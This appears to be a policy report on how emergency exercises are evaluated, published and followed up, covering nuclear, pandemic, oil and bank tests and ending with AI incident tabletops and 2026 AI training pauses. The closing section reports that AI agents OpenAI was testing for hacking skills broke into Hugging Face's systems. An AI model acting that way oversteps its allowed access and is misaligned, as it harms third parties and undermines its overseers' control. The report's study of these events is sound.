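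Times are more useful to an outsider than grades. The 2005 report lists 27 messages from Romania with the time at which the information was valid, the time the IAEA received it, and the time other countries could read it on the agency's emergency website. The first notification of a general emergency described the situation at 03:14. Romania submitted it at 04:49, and it appeared on the site at 06:31, more than three hours after the accident began. By the second afternoon, some messages appeared within five minutes. The agency also sent important messages by fax, so the website times may exaggerate the delay. Readers can still use them to see where the delays occurred and check whether the next exercise was faster, which they can't do with grades like "satisfactory".

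The public accounts of other ConvEx-3 exercises are less informative. AFP's *Nuclear accident exercise in Mexico a 'success', IAEA says* (2008) reported that the IAEA official who had led both the preparation and the evaluation of the 2008 exercise called it a success because it had shown strengths and weak points. This standard is sensible, but almost no exercise could fail it. *43-hour Global Drill* (Martincic and Obrentz, 2008) described lessons from the exercise in the IAEA's magazine.

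The IAEA's annual report for 2021 described that year's exercise mostly by what was done for the first time, such as 112 laboratories around the world sending in rapid analyses of radiation measurements. The closing statement for the 2025 exercise also lists innovations and mentions no particular failure. In it, the IAEA promised to compile feedback and use a final report to prepare for a conference in Riyadh that December, but did not say whether the report would be public. The agency also planned a technical meeting on the lessons. WHO (2025) published a short account of its own part, which describes the scenario and the tasks but gives no findings.

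### Epidemics: the country owns the report

WHO monitors countries' readiness under the International Health Regulations in four ways. Governments must submit a self-assessment every year. The other three are voluntary: an external evaluation by visiting experts, simulation exercises, and after-action reviews of real emergencies. More than 100 countries have agreed to an external evaluation, and WHO publishes these evaluations with a score for each capacity.

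Each country owns its exercises and after-action reviews. WHO may supply the method and the facilitators, but the government decides whether anyone else may read the report. Nobody can calculate what share of reports becomes public, because the Regulations do not require governments to register every exercise they hold. The published reports are probably not a fair sample, since a ministry has more reason to release a report that makes it look competent.

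WHO has more control over the evidence in exercises it runs itself. In Exercise Crystal, WHO staff record whether each country responds, so the participants do not grade themselves. But the regional totals WHO publishes do not name the countries it could not reach by telephone, so a country that wants to know whether its warnings would reach a neighbor would have to ask.

### Self-evaluation and secrecy are separate problems

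Either an independent evaluator or the participants themselves can assess an exercise, and in both cases the findings can be public or secret. The examples so far include all four combinations.

| | Findings mostly restricted | Findings published |
|---|---|---|
| Participants or organizers evaluate | IEA oil exercises; IAEA's ConvEx-2b (2020) | ConvEx-3 in 2005 and 2013 |
| Outsiders evaluate | IAEA mission to Barakah (2026) | GAO's audits of the oil tests; WHO's external evaluations |

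On 17 May 2026 a drone strike targeted an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of Barakah, the nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates that was the setting for ConvEx-3 in 2021. At the government's request, an IAEA mission then reviewed the plant's safety and emergency arrangements. Gulf News' *IAEA commends UAE emergency response at Barakah plant* (2026) describes the results in general terms. The experts praised the regulator's oversight and the country's response, and they recommended better emergency arrangements, more resilient infrastructure and closer coordination. The article does not identify which equipment was vulnerable, and publishing that could help another attacker.

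Each problem needs its own remedy. Publication lets outsiders criticize a self-evaluation, but it does not help if the evaluator never looked at the difficult part. An independent evaluator may find the difficult part, but the evaluated ministry can ignore the finding if no one else sees it. Publishing evaluations costs much less than sending independent observers to 60 capitals.

### Crimson Contagion and the oil audits

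The American pandemic exercise Crimson Contagion shows what can happen to restricted findings. The Department of Health and Human Services ran it from January to August 2019 and ended it with a four-day functional exercise. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and coalitions, and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, travelers brought a new influenza virus from China to the United States, where 110 million people were expected to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

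The department's draft report of October 2019 described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. States did not know how to request supplies or what the federal government had in stock. The country could not quickly make enough masks, ventilators and medicines, and the response had no clear source of money. The draft was marked "not to be disclosed." *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* (Sanger, Lipton, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) described it in The New York Times on 19 March 2020, seven weeks after the government had declared Covid a public health emergency. By then, states were competing for masks. Britain's findings from Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic exercise, also became public only during Covid.

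The dates do not support the conclusion that publication would have prevented the shortages. The first reports of the new disease came at the end of December 2019, little more than two months after the draft, and nobody could have built a mask industry in that time. Specialists had also been warning in public for years that the country depended on foreign medical supplies, so publicity alone had not solved that problem.

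Secrecy probably did more to prevent the easier repairs. The 38 states that had not taken part could have learned from the report that the request system was confusing, and two months is long enough to agree on a form and a telephone number. Congress could have asked who was in charge before it mattered. The participants knew about the problems and had not fixed them by March either, but secrecy meant that nobody else had a chance to.

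The oil tests of the 1980s were also sensitive, yet the public learned much more about them because Congress had GAO review the tests. The auditors had access to internal papers, so they could compare what the United States told its partners with what officials wrote to one another. The papers showed that officials wanted to minimize controversy, which no survey of participants would have revealed. GAO also printed the Energy Department's objections alongside its own conclusions, which gives readers a basis for disagreeing with the auditors.

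GAO could inspect only the American side of AST-5, and its assessment appeared in 1987, more than a year after the test. The IEA had no parliament that could order an audit of the whole exercise, and the external auditors of international organizations mainly examine accounts and management. The closest substitute would be for several national audit offices to examine their own governments during the same exercise and publish their findings together.

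### The case for keeping findings confidential, and the case against

The most common argument for confidentiality is that officials may leave a criticism out of the report if they expect to read it in the newspaper. This is plausible, but the reports on nuclear exercises offer some evidence against it. In 2005 the United Nations humanitarian office graded itself "unsatisfactory" on all four objectives it tested, and Romania, the host, admitted that its decision-makers' responsibilities were not clearly defined. The national authorities saw the draft and still asked for publication. In 2013 Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported that it needed more experts for round-the-clock cover and lacked the agreements to share non-public information with Morocco or the IAEA. However, the 2005 evaluators may not have expected a wide audience, and nobody knows what participants left out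 in either year.

Security is a better reason to withhold results, but it applies to fewer findings. Knowing about a weak point in a reactor's power supply can help an attacker. It is harder to see how an attacker could use the fact that a foreign ministry took three hours to approve a message. The NRC publishes its inspection findings on each American plant's emergency preparedness but withholds the details of security weaknesses.

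Publication can also hurt the reputation of careful participants, because a country that looks harder for faults will find more. The IAEA warns about this in its published peer reviews of national preparedness. In its report on a 2022 follow-up mission to Hungary, for example, it stated that the number of recommendations does not measure a country's preparedness and cautioned against using it to compare countries, though journalists may still do so.

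The most serious objection to publication is that it can make governments choose easier exercises. The American record gives some support for this. Criticism of AST-4 seems to have led the government to change its policy on emergency stocks, as advocates of openness would hope, but also to press for a much narrower test the next time. GAO's report was only one source of the criticism, so a rule against publishing audits might not have changed either outcome.

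However, confidential findings put pressure on few people. The office that runs the exercise usually does not control the budget for repairs, and a minister who has never heard of a weakness will not fund a fix. Other countries cannot learn from the mistake, and they may rely on a neighbor that is not ready. Confidential findings also often become public eventually. The findings from Crimson Contagion came out when they were least useful to the public and most damaging to the government.

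Some organizers publish combined results instead. The NEA coordinates a series of nuclear exercises called INEX, which countries carry out at home and then discuss together. NEA (2007) summarized the main results of the national exercises in INEX 3 and the needs participants had identified, including help with decisions on food, travel and trade after an accident. The agency also planned a public report on the latest round, according to NEA's *INEX-6 workshop, 50th WPNEM meeting, chart the next phase in emergency preparedness*. Countries can learn about common problems from combined results without any of them being embarrassed, but that also means the country with the worst problem faces little pressure to fix it.

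### What bank stress tests add

Bank regulators have also argued about whether to publish the results of their stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would survive an imaginary recession. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) reviews the economic theory and concludes that disclosure is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability, but identifies four costs.

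- Banks that lend to one another share the risk of bad luck. If everyone learns in advance which bank is weak, the others may stop lending to it.
- Banks may choose investments that look good in the test instead of the best ones.
- Investors may give the published result too much weight because they know that everyone else has seen it. This can start a run on a bank.
- Traders may do less research of their own, so regulators learn less from market prices.

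The second cost applies directly to exercises, since a ministry can also prepare for the test at the expense of the emergency. The third may apply to tourism and trade, because travelers could avoid a country after one bad report on its hospitals. The other two depend on financial markets and have no close equivalent. The comparison also exaggerates the danger for governments, because bad news can make a bank collapse within days, while a health ministry would survive it.

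Two bank tests show why a test's difficulty matters as much as disclosure of its results. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks and published the results by name. Ten needed a combined total of about $75 billion more capital, and the government was ready to supply it if investors did not. The results helped restore confidence. In July 2010 European supervisors published the results of a test of 91 banks, of which only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. European supervisors had more reason to fear a bad result, since there was no comparable fund to support banks that failed the test. The two episodes differ in many other ways, but they suggest that publishing the results of an easy test can be worse than publishing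 nothing, because people may believe those results.

### An illustrative calculation

The trade-off between publication and difficulty is easier to see with numbers. The following figures are invented.

A state can choose a hard exercise, which finds a flaw with a probability of 0.6, or an easy one, which finds a flaw with a probability of 0.1. Repairing a flaw is worth 10 to the state. If the organizers publish the flaw, the state loses 20 from the embarrassment. The probability that the state repairs a flaw is 0.3 if the flaw is secret and 0.9 if it is public.

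Under secrecy, each flaw found is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the state on average. The hard exercise is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the easy one 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the state chooses the hard one. Under publication, each flaw found is worth 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11. The hard exercise is then worth −6.6 and the easy one −1.1, so the state chooses the easy one. The expected number of repairs is the probability of finding a flaw times the probability of repairing it.

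| Rule | Exercise | Value to the state | Expected repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, state chooses | Hard | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Published, state chooses | Easy | −1.1 | 0.09 |
| Published, hard exercise compulsory | Hard | −6.6 | 0.54 |

Publishing the results triples the chance that the state repairs a known flaw, but it halves the number of repairs if the state can choose the exercise. Publication combined with a compulsory hard exercise produces three times as many repairs as secrecy.

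The state's choice depends on how much harm embarrassment would do. If that harm were below 9, the expected value of the repair would exceed it, and the state would choose the hard exercise even if the results were published. The 2005 nuclear report, which the participating authorities wanted published, suggests that the harm is sometimes that low. It may be much higher for a government whose neighbors already distrust it.

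The comparison also depends on how often states repair flaws that are kept secret. If they repaired only one in ten, the hard secret exercise would produce 0.06 repairs, fewer than the easy published one. If they repaired nine in ten, publication would add no repairs, and its only purpose would be to inform other countries.

The calculation also assumes that the state has to hold some exercise. If the results are published, even the easy exercise has a negative value, so a state that could stay away would, and no repairs would be made. A compulsory hard exercise therefore needs a rule on attendance and a rule on content, and someone other than the state has to judge whether the content is hard. Most international exercises have neither rule. The system for American nuclear plants comes closest, because the NRC requires the plants to take part, restricts easy scenarios and publishes the results.

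Finally, the example leaves out rewards for doing well. Suppose a clean result in a hard exercise earned the state public credit, and a clean result in an easy one earned none. If results were published, the state would choose the hard exercise only if the credit were worth at least about 14. Outsiders could give credit this way only if they could tell the two exercises apart, so organizers would have to publish the scenario afterwards as well as the score.

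A deadline could change the incentives without making the hard exercise compulsory. Organizers could, for example, keep a flaw secret for a year and publish it only if the state had not repaired it by then. If the threat of publication alone raised the repair rate to 0.9, each flaw found would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 to the state. The hard exercise would be worth 4.2 and the easy one 0.7, so the state would choose the hard one and be better off than under full secrecy. Expected repairs would be 0.54, the same as if the hard exercise were compulsory. But the state would have a strong reason to declare a flaw repaired when it was not, so the rule would work only if an outsider checked the repair.

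## What happens to the recommendations

After an exercise, someone has to fix the weakness behind each finding. An evaluator writes a recommendation, and a person with authority accepts it. The recommendation then needs an owner and funding. The owner carries it out, and a later exercise or a real emergency shows whether the fix worked.

Recommendations are lost at each of these stages. Evaluators may word a recommendation so vaguely that nobody can tell when it has been carried out. Ministers may accept only the easy ones. An owner without a budget can write a plan but cannot hire nurses. The work then competes with more urgent tasks, and the people who understood the problem move to other jobs. Testing whether the fix works costs more money and may embarrass an office that has already reported success.

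Modest losses at each stage of follow-up can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exercise reveals 100 weaknesses and that 80 percent survive each of five stages. Evaluators write 80 recommendations, managers accept 64, about 51 get an owner and money, 41 lead to a repair, and someone tests 33 of the repairs. This can happen without anyone being especially careless. In practice the stages are not independent, because a recommendation that a minister cares about may get through all of them, while one without a sponsor may stop at the first.

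### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

The best-documented case is a national exercise, but it matters internationally because the International Health Regulations rely on what each country can do at home. A government that ignores the findings of its own exercises therefore weakens the international system too.

In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a command post exercise that simulated a severe influenza pandemic affecting half the population. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) traces what happened to its findings. The exercise produced four key learning points and 22 detailed lessons, and its report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand fast enough. Organizations had planned separately, and officials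 relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu instead of the written plans.

Some of the findings were hard to act on because of their wording. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Table of Lessons Identified* (2023) lists the four key points. One was that the capacity to move extra resources into key areas was "currently lacking" in some places, which an official could check by counting staff and beds. Another was that the public's reaction to a very bad pandemic "needs to be better understood," but there is no obvious point at which that work would be finished. A third was that the government should consider changes to the law, which, taken literally, it could have done in a single meeting.

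Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in a subcommittee of the National Security Council in February 2017. Prime Minister Theresa May called it the greatest risk the country faced. The subcommittee agreed to consider whether people without essential jobs should stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. These ideas went further than Cygnus had, but nobody at the meeting referred to the exercise's main conclusion, that the country was not ready.

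In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work. Its outline plan covered hospital care, adult social care, excess deaths, staff absence in critical industries, draft legislation and public communication. The plan left out all three ideas that the subcommittee had agreed to pursue a few weeks earlier.

The board had someone responsible for the work but not enough money or staff. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned the National Security Adviser about "a lack of resource committed to the programme." All the work was originally due to be finished by early 2018. In April 2018 the two responsible ministers reported that much had been achieved, listed actions for another 12 months, and promised an update in early 2019. The subcommittee that had ordered the work never met after February 2017. The board did not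 meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, when Covid was already spreading in China.

Government officials later divided the 22 lessons into three groups in a progress table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

| Status | Lessons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully addressed | 8 | 36% |
| Partially addressed | 6 | 27% |
| Work still going on | 8 | 36% |

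The table dates from 26 June 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*. Covid had reached Britain about five months earlier, so probably no more than eight lessons were complete when it arrived. In Scotland, eight of the 22 were incomplete when the pandemic struck, which suggests that Scotland had done better. But the two counts have different dates, and officials may have defined "complete" differently.

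The finished work included a draft influenza bill, which saved time in a real emergency by becoming the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. The unfinished work included plans for extra capacity in health and social care and a review of the 2011 national influenza strategy.

### Why the work stopped

The immediate cause was Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 Hammond's unit decided to pause all but a few essential activities. Northern Ireland also paused its work on health and social care capacity and did not resume it before Covid. In Scotland the equivalent board held no meetings between November 2018 and June 2019, partly because officials were busy with Yellowhammer. The Welsh board did not finish its work either, apparently because it was waiting for the British board to update the 2011 strategy.

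Moving the staff was defensible because a no-deal departure, unlike a pandemic, had a known date. Ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped with Covid, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. But the pandemic program had been short of resources since 2017 and had already missed its first deadline. The Inquiry concluded that it would not have finished on time even without Yellowhammer.

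Interruptions like this were also common. A senior Cabinet Office official testified that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the office to set other work aside. That averages more than two a year, so a follow-up program that requires a year without such emergencies may never be finished.

Money was only part of the problem, because in the Inquiry's view the preparedness system had also become so complicated that nobody was clearly accountable. Ministers and officials changed jobs often and took their knowledge with them. Between 2003 and 2016 the same problems came up repeatedly in exercises, including testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity. Protective equipment, for example, came up in two Scottish exercises in 2016 and again in the preparations for Cygnus. When Covid arrived, Scotland still hadn't finished its work on fitting masks properly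 to the staff who would wear them.

People outside central government could do little about this because few of them knew the findings. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not get the Cygnus report until 2020, after another organization had gone to court.

The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if governments had acted on their past exercises. This is plausible for care homes and protective equipment, but it is less clear how much the 22 Cygnus lessons alone would have helped. The UK Government's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* explains that the exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or to find ways of preventing widespread transmission. A government that had carried out all 22 lessons could still have entered 2020 without a system for mass testing or quarantine. A completion rate measures how well an organization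 follows up on an exercise's findings, and Cygnus did not test for some of the weaknesses that mattered most.

### What "closed" can mean

Offices that track recommendations usually give each one a status, such as open or closed, which depends on what the office accepts as proof. In the Cygnus table, officials counted six lessons as partially addressed "by the development of new plans and policies." A new plan is a proper fix if the weakness was a missing plan, but not if it was a shortage of care workers.

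Work on Britain's ports shows the difference between closing a recommendation and being prepared. In 2017 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, found that several organizations shared responsibility for health at the border but had no document describing how they should work together. The agency wrote a description of their roles. If the recommendation had been to clarify who does what, an official could have closed it then, but travelers with an infectious disease would still have needed somewhere to go. The health department did not agree until November 2019 to a program of emergency plans for all significant ports, exercises to test those plans, and quarantine facilities, and the work was incomplete when Covid arrived.

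A program can also reassure people simply by existing. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had heard about Cygnus and the Readiness Board and believed everything was in hand, because there was a structure with resources behind it. About four months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year.

The UK Government's current *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* is stricter and distinguishes between identifying a lesson, implementing it and embedding it. Officials should call a lesson implemented only when it has led to measurable changes in behavior and they have evidence of better practice, and embedded only when people have kept up the change over time and still show it in practice. One need identified in Cygnus was a central store of plans and guidance. Under these definitions, opening a website would not count as implementing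 that lesson. An evaluator could call a local planner without warning and see whether she can find the current plan.

Recommendations that create recurring duties are particularly easy to close too early. The Inquiry's eighth recommendation asked the four governments of the United Kingdom to report to their legislatures on emergency preparedness at least every three years. Each report should include the risks, the costs of accepting them, a timetable and progress on earlier recommendations. In a June 2025 update, eleven months after the recommendation, the UK Government (2025) marked it closed. That is reasonable if "closed" means the government has set up the reporting. But the reporting has no end date, so a missed report in 2028 or 2031 would show that the government had closed the recommendation without securing the practice. A better label would be "in force," with the date of the next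 report.

### What Exercise Pegasus tested

The Inquiry also recommended a pandemic exercise across the United Kingdom at least every three years. The government acted fairly quickly, starting Exercise Pegasus 14 months later, in September 2025. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island.

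Pegasus corrected some of the flaws in Cygnus. Its players had to consider how to contain a disease other than influenza. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the groups in which local emergency services and councils plan together, had taken part in Cygnus. The government planned to include every department, the devolved governments and representatives of the local forums in Pegasus. The sessions were weeks apart, so the players could face the outbreak at different stages, as the Inquiry had asked.

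Exercise Pegasus was still a limited test of the repairs. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* explains that the organizers chose objectives that were reasonably likely to teach them something useful and did not try to assess all pandemic arrangements. Regional health teams were not expected to ask hospitals and other providers for more than the exercise workbooks required. A workbook can show whether a hospital has a plan for extra beds, but it is weaker evidence that the hospital could staff them, which was one of the main doubts after Cygnus.

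Some old complaints also came back. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that feedback from 17 local forums on Exercise Solaris, a tabletop held to prepare for Pegasus, mentioned inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources. These complaints are too broad to prove that a particular Cygnus lesson had failed, but they are what one would expect if local planners still lacked the clear central guidance recommended after Cygnus nine years earlier.

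The full findings of Pegasus are not yet public. The government planned a further phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and promised a report the following winter. The Inquiry had recommended publishing a report within three months of the end of an exercise and an action plan within six. If Pegasus ended on 30 October 2025, the report was due at the end of January 2026 and the plan at the end of April. If it ends with the recovery phase, the report is due some time in the autumn, so a winter report would probably be late either way. Waiting for the last phase allows the government to publish one complete account, but it also means that local planners wait more than a year for findings from the first session.

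The government did use early findings before then. In March 2026 it published a new pandemic strategy, which drew on both Pegasus and Covid and replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. The work that followed Cygnus had included reviewing the old strategy, and the replacement came more than nine years after that exercise.

The UK government press release *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes a list of measures as "concrete action already taken," but every item is in the future tense. Officials will continue to replenish stocks of protective equipment, build up supplies for testing, and create services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, all of which would add capacity if completed. They will also review departments' response plans, draft a bill and review what data they need, which would produce documents. Funding of around £1 billion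 makes this follow-up more credible than the one in 2017. However, the release does not separate what Pegasus revealed from what the government already knew from Covid, so readers cannot use it to check which Pegasus findings led to fixes.

### Recommendations that governments reject

An organization may also leave a recommendation undone because it costs too much or solves the wrong problem. The oil tests of the 1980s offer a rare record of a government's reasons. In May 1984 the House Committee on Government Operations, which had criticized American performance in AST-4, told the Energy Department how to prepare for AST-5. A table in GAO's audit of AST-5, *International Energy Agency* (1987), shows what the department did about the committee's nine recommendations, which make ten items because one has two parts.

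| The committee's recommendation | Carried out? | The department's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settle policy disputes within the administration before the test | Yes | – |
| Make sure officials know the procedures | Yes | – |
| Design the test to review emergency policies thoroughly | No | Nobody could simulate an emergency well enough to judge a policy |
| Involve other federal agencies as much as possible | No | Only agencies with a direct role in international sharing were needed |
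| Involve more states, members of Congress and outside groups | No | They had no direct role, and training them would be a burden |
| Examine the effects of a shortage at home | No | The test would show nothing meaningful about them |
| Create and test a fair-sharing system | No | The market and the emergency reserve would produce enough oil |
| Otherwise, be ready to issue mandatory supply orders | No | The department could develop a method quickly and did not expect to owe oil |
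| Create and test a public information campaign | No | People would not respond genuinely in an artificial test |
| Agree with other countries on more timely and accurate data | Attempted | Antitrust law caused problems, and the department's alternative came too late |

The department carried out two of the ten items, attempted one and declined seven. Reporting only the 20 percent completion rate would hide the differences among the other eight. The department tried to get better data, and the members' compromise of leaving errors in the reports gave the players some realistic practice. The department also had a fair point about the information campaign, although staff could still have practiced writing and approving the messages.

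The department's reasons for refusing the supply orders were much weaker. The committee had offered the orders as a fallback in case the department rejected fair sharing. The department rejected both, partly because it did not expect the United States ever to owe oil to other members, although the country had owed some in AST-4 two years earlier. If the forecast was wrong, the government had no tested way to supply the oil it owed.

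Still, outsiders can argue with these reasons because the department gave them. In February 2017, British ministers discussed ideas about staying at home and controlling transmission, but these were simply missing from the April work plan. If the Readiness Board had rejected them in writing, a minister might have objected.

A recommendation can also become obsolete. Once the IEA's members relied on stock releases, a costly system of supply orders would have had little use. But in 1985 the orders were still the American fallback, so the later change does not excuse the refusal that year.

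The Covid pandemic disrupted a more recent proposal. In its 2019 report, *A World at Risk*, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel convened by WHO and the World Bank, called on the United Nations to hold at least two system-wide exercises by September 2020, including one on the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen. The recommendation was well made, with a responsible body, a specific number of exercises and a deadline. Four months later, the agencies that would have taken part were responding to Covid. The pandemic tested much of what a general exercise would have covered, so postponing that exercise was sensible. But the pandemic was a poorer substitute for the deliberate-release exercise, in which health agencies would also have had to work with criminal investigators and security services.

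An honest record therefore needs more than two labels. An office can mark each recommendation as done, open, rejected or overtaken by events, and give a reason for either of the last two. Someone outside the office should be able to challenge that reason, because an office can also call a recommendation overtaken when nobody wanted to do the work.

### Tracking systems and their own unfinished business

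Keeping such a record takes substantial work, and NATO has struggled with it despite having staff dedicated to learning from its large military exercises. NATO's auditors examined its system for handling lessons from exercises in 2016. Nine years later, in a document disclosed by NATO (2025), the board overseeing the alliance's resources was still concerned about limited progress on three of the auditors' recommendations.

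- Subordinate commands were to feed what they learned in exercises into the lessons process.
- One party was to be responsible for monitoring that process for each exercise.
- The commands were to adopt a common framework to keep the data accurate and of good quality.

The database is incomplete without the first recommendation, and readers cannot trust its entries without the third. The second matters most for follow-up, because if several offices share the monitoring, each can assume that another is doing it. The audit did have some effect, since other 2016 recommendations had been completed. But after nine years, an alliance with a permanent headquarters and regular exercises had not finished repairing its tracking system, and a small international secretariat would probably find such repairs harder.

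Some British bodies now report on their progress at fixed intervals. In May 2025 the UK Health Security Agency gave its advisory board an annual paper on its progress with the lessons from 2023 and on the new lessons from 2024 (UKHSA, 2025). This puts old lessons back on the agenda after public interest has faded. The government has had a public dashboard for the Covid Inquiry's recommendations since November 2025 (Cabinet Office, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations*, 2025). Publication makes it harder to drop a recommendation unnoticed, but the status it is given may still be wrong.

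A tracking system also does not fund the work it tracks. In July 2004, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and Louisiana officials held Hurricane Pam, a tabletop exercise about a major hurricane striking New Orleans. Government Executive's *Disaster Drills*, drawing partly on a book by the journalists Christopher Cooper and Robert Block, reports that FEMA canceled much of the follow-up for lack of funds. One unanswered question was how to move evacuees out of short-term shelter in the Superdome, the city's stadium. Thousands of people were stranded there after Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

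The exercise had also hidden part of the problem. When participants asked about ice or generators, FEMA staff assured them that contracts were in place, and the discussion moved on. FEMA then could not deliver much of what it had promised. Checking those contracts would have taken little effort, but nobody had reason to recommend it because the players believed the problem was solved.

Pam led to one clear improvement. Louisiana had had trouble with contraflow, in which police reverse one side of a highway so that all lanes lead out of the city. Evacuations went much better after the exercise. The state could fix contraflow by changing its procedures, whereas housing thousands of evacuees required money and an agreement between several governments. If that difference is typical, a high completion rate may mainly mean that an organization has finished the easy items. Weighting recommendations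 by importance would help, as long as the weights are set before anyone knows which recommendations will be finished.

### Where a completion rate is not possible

Follow-up figures exist for Cygnus and AST-5 because a public inquiry and a congressional auditor obtained internal papers. These two cases are a poor basis for estimating how often governments follow up in general, because inquiries tend to examine disasters and Congress had asked for the oil audit after a dispute. An exercise whose recommendations were quietly carried out would prompt neither an inquiry nor an audit.

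The completion rate for recommendations from health exercises worldwide is unknown, mainly because there is no complete register of exercises and therefore no full list of recommendations. Ministries would also have to agree on what counts as complete. In the British table, 36 percent of the Cygnus lessons were fully addressed, but the figure rises to 64 percent if partially addressed lessons are included.

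The findings of the IEA's current exercises are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the recommendations or any fixes that followed. The AST-5 table records what one government did with its own legislature's advice, which is little evidence of how the IEA treats the findings of an ERE.

The IAEA's record allows only a rough comparison. The public reports on ConvEx-3 cover exercises in 2005 and 2013, with another full exercise between them. If a problem appears in both reports, officials may have ignored it, or they may have fixed it soon after the first exercise and lost the fix when staff changed. In 2020 the IAEA planned to share an evaluation on a secure website, but sharing it would not show that anyone used it.

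To measure follow-up, the IAEA could number each recommendation, keep the same number across exercises, and repeat the task that failed. For example, after the 2005 exercise, one telephone call would have shown whether the European Commission's team could now reach the agency's media service.

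## AI emergency exercises and real AI pauses so far

Governments have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, and in 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their training for safety and security reasons. An AI halt would require both making a joint decision and actually stopping work. The exercises so far have been discussions of other kinds of emergency, and the two companies stopped separately.

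### Exercises on AI incidents

The American cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia discussing a cyberattack involving an AI system. They looked at what companies and agencies should tell each other, and at gaps in their response plans. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services among the participants, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department.

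CISA followed up on this exercise better than many organizers do. It drafted a playbook for handling AI security incidents, then tested the draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators in a second tabletop exercise (*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). The agency released the playbook in January 2025 as guidance for sharing information voluntarily. Its exercise page includes the first scenario but no evaluation of either exercise, so outsiders can't tell how well the participants did. Neither exercise required anyone to stop anything, and telling the government about an attack costs a company much less than halting a training run.

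The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a smaller event, a crisis simulation on AI and national security that the think tank ran alongside a university symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Such a workshop can teach people about a problem, but it does not test any government's procedures.

The most demanding scenario came from three tabletop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research institute RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and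 funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.

The crisis became harder in the second half, when a competitor to FlowGPT appeared with the same abilities and few safety limits. It was an open-weight model, meaning its developer had published the trained model for anyone to run. The government could pressure the company behind FlowGPT, but it had no similar way to control the new model.

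The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They needed help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow. A government considering a halt would face all three problems, so the tabletops are useful preparation. But each session involved only one country's cabinet, and the players were dealing with the misuse of finished models. They did not have to persuade a foreign government to stop training new ones.

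None of these exercises rehearsed an international halt to AI training.

### What OpenAI stopped in August

The real pauses began after an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

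OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, describes several stops. Right after the break-in, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

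During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued too. The company restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The decision was voluntary. However, OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it would delay the release. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI did not say who had ordered the training pause.

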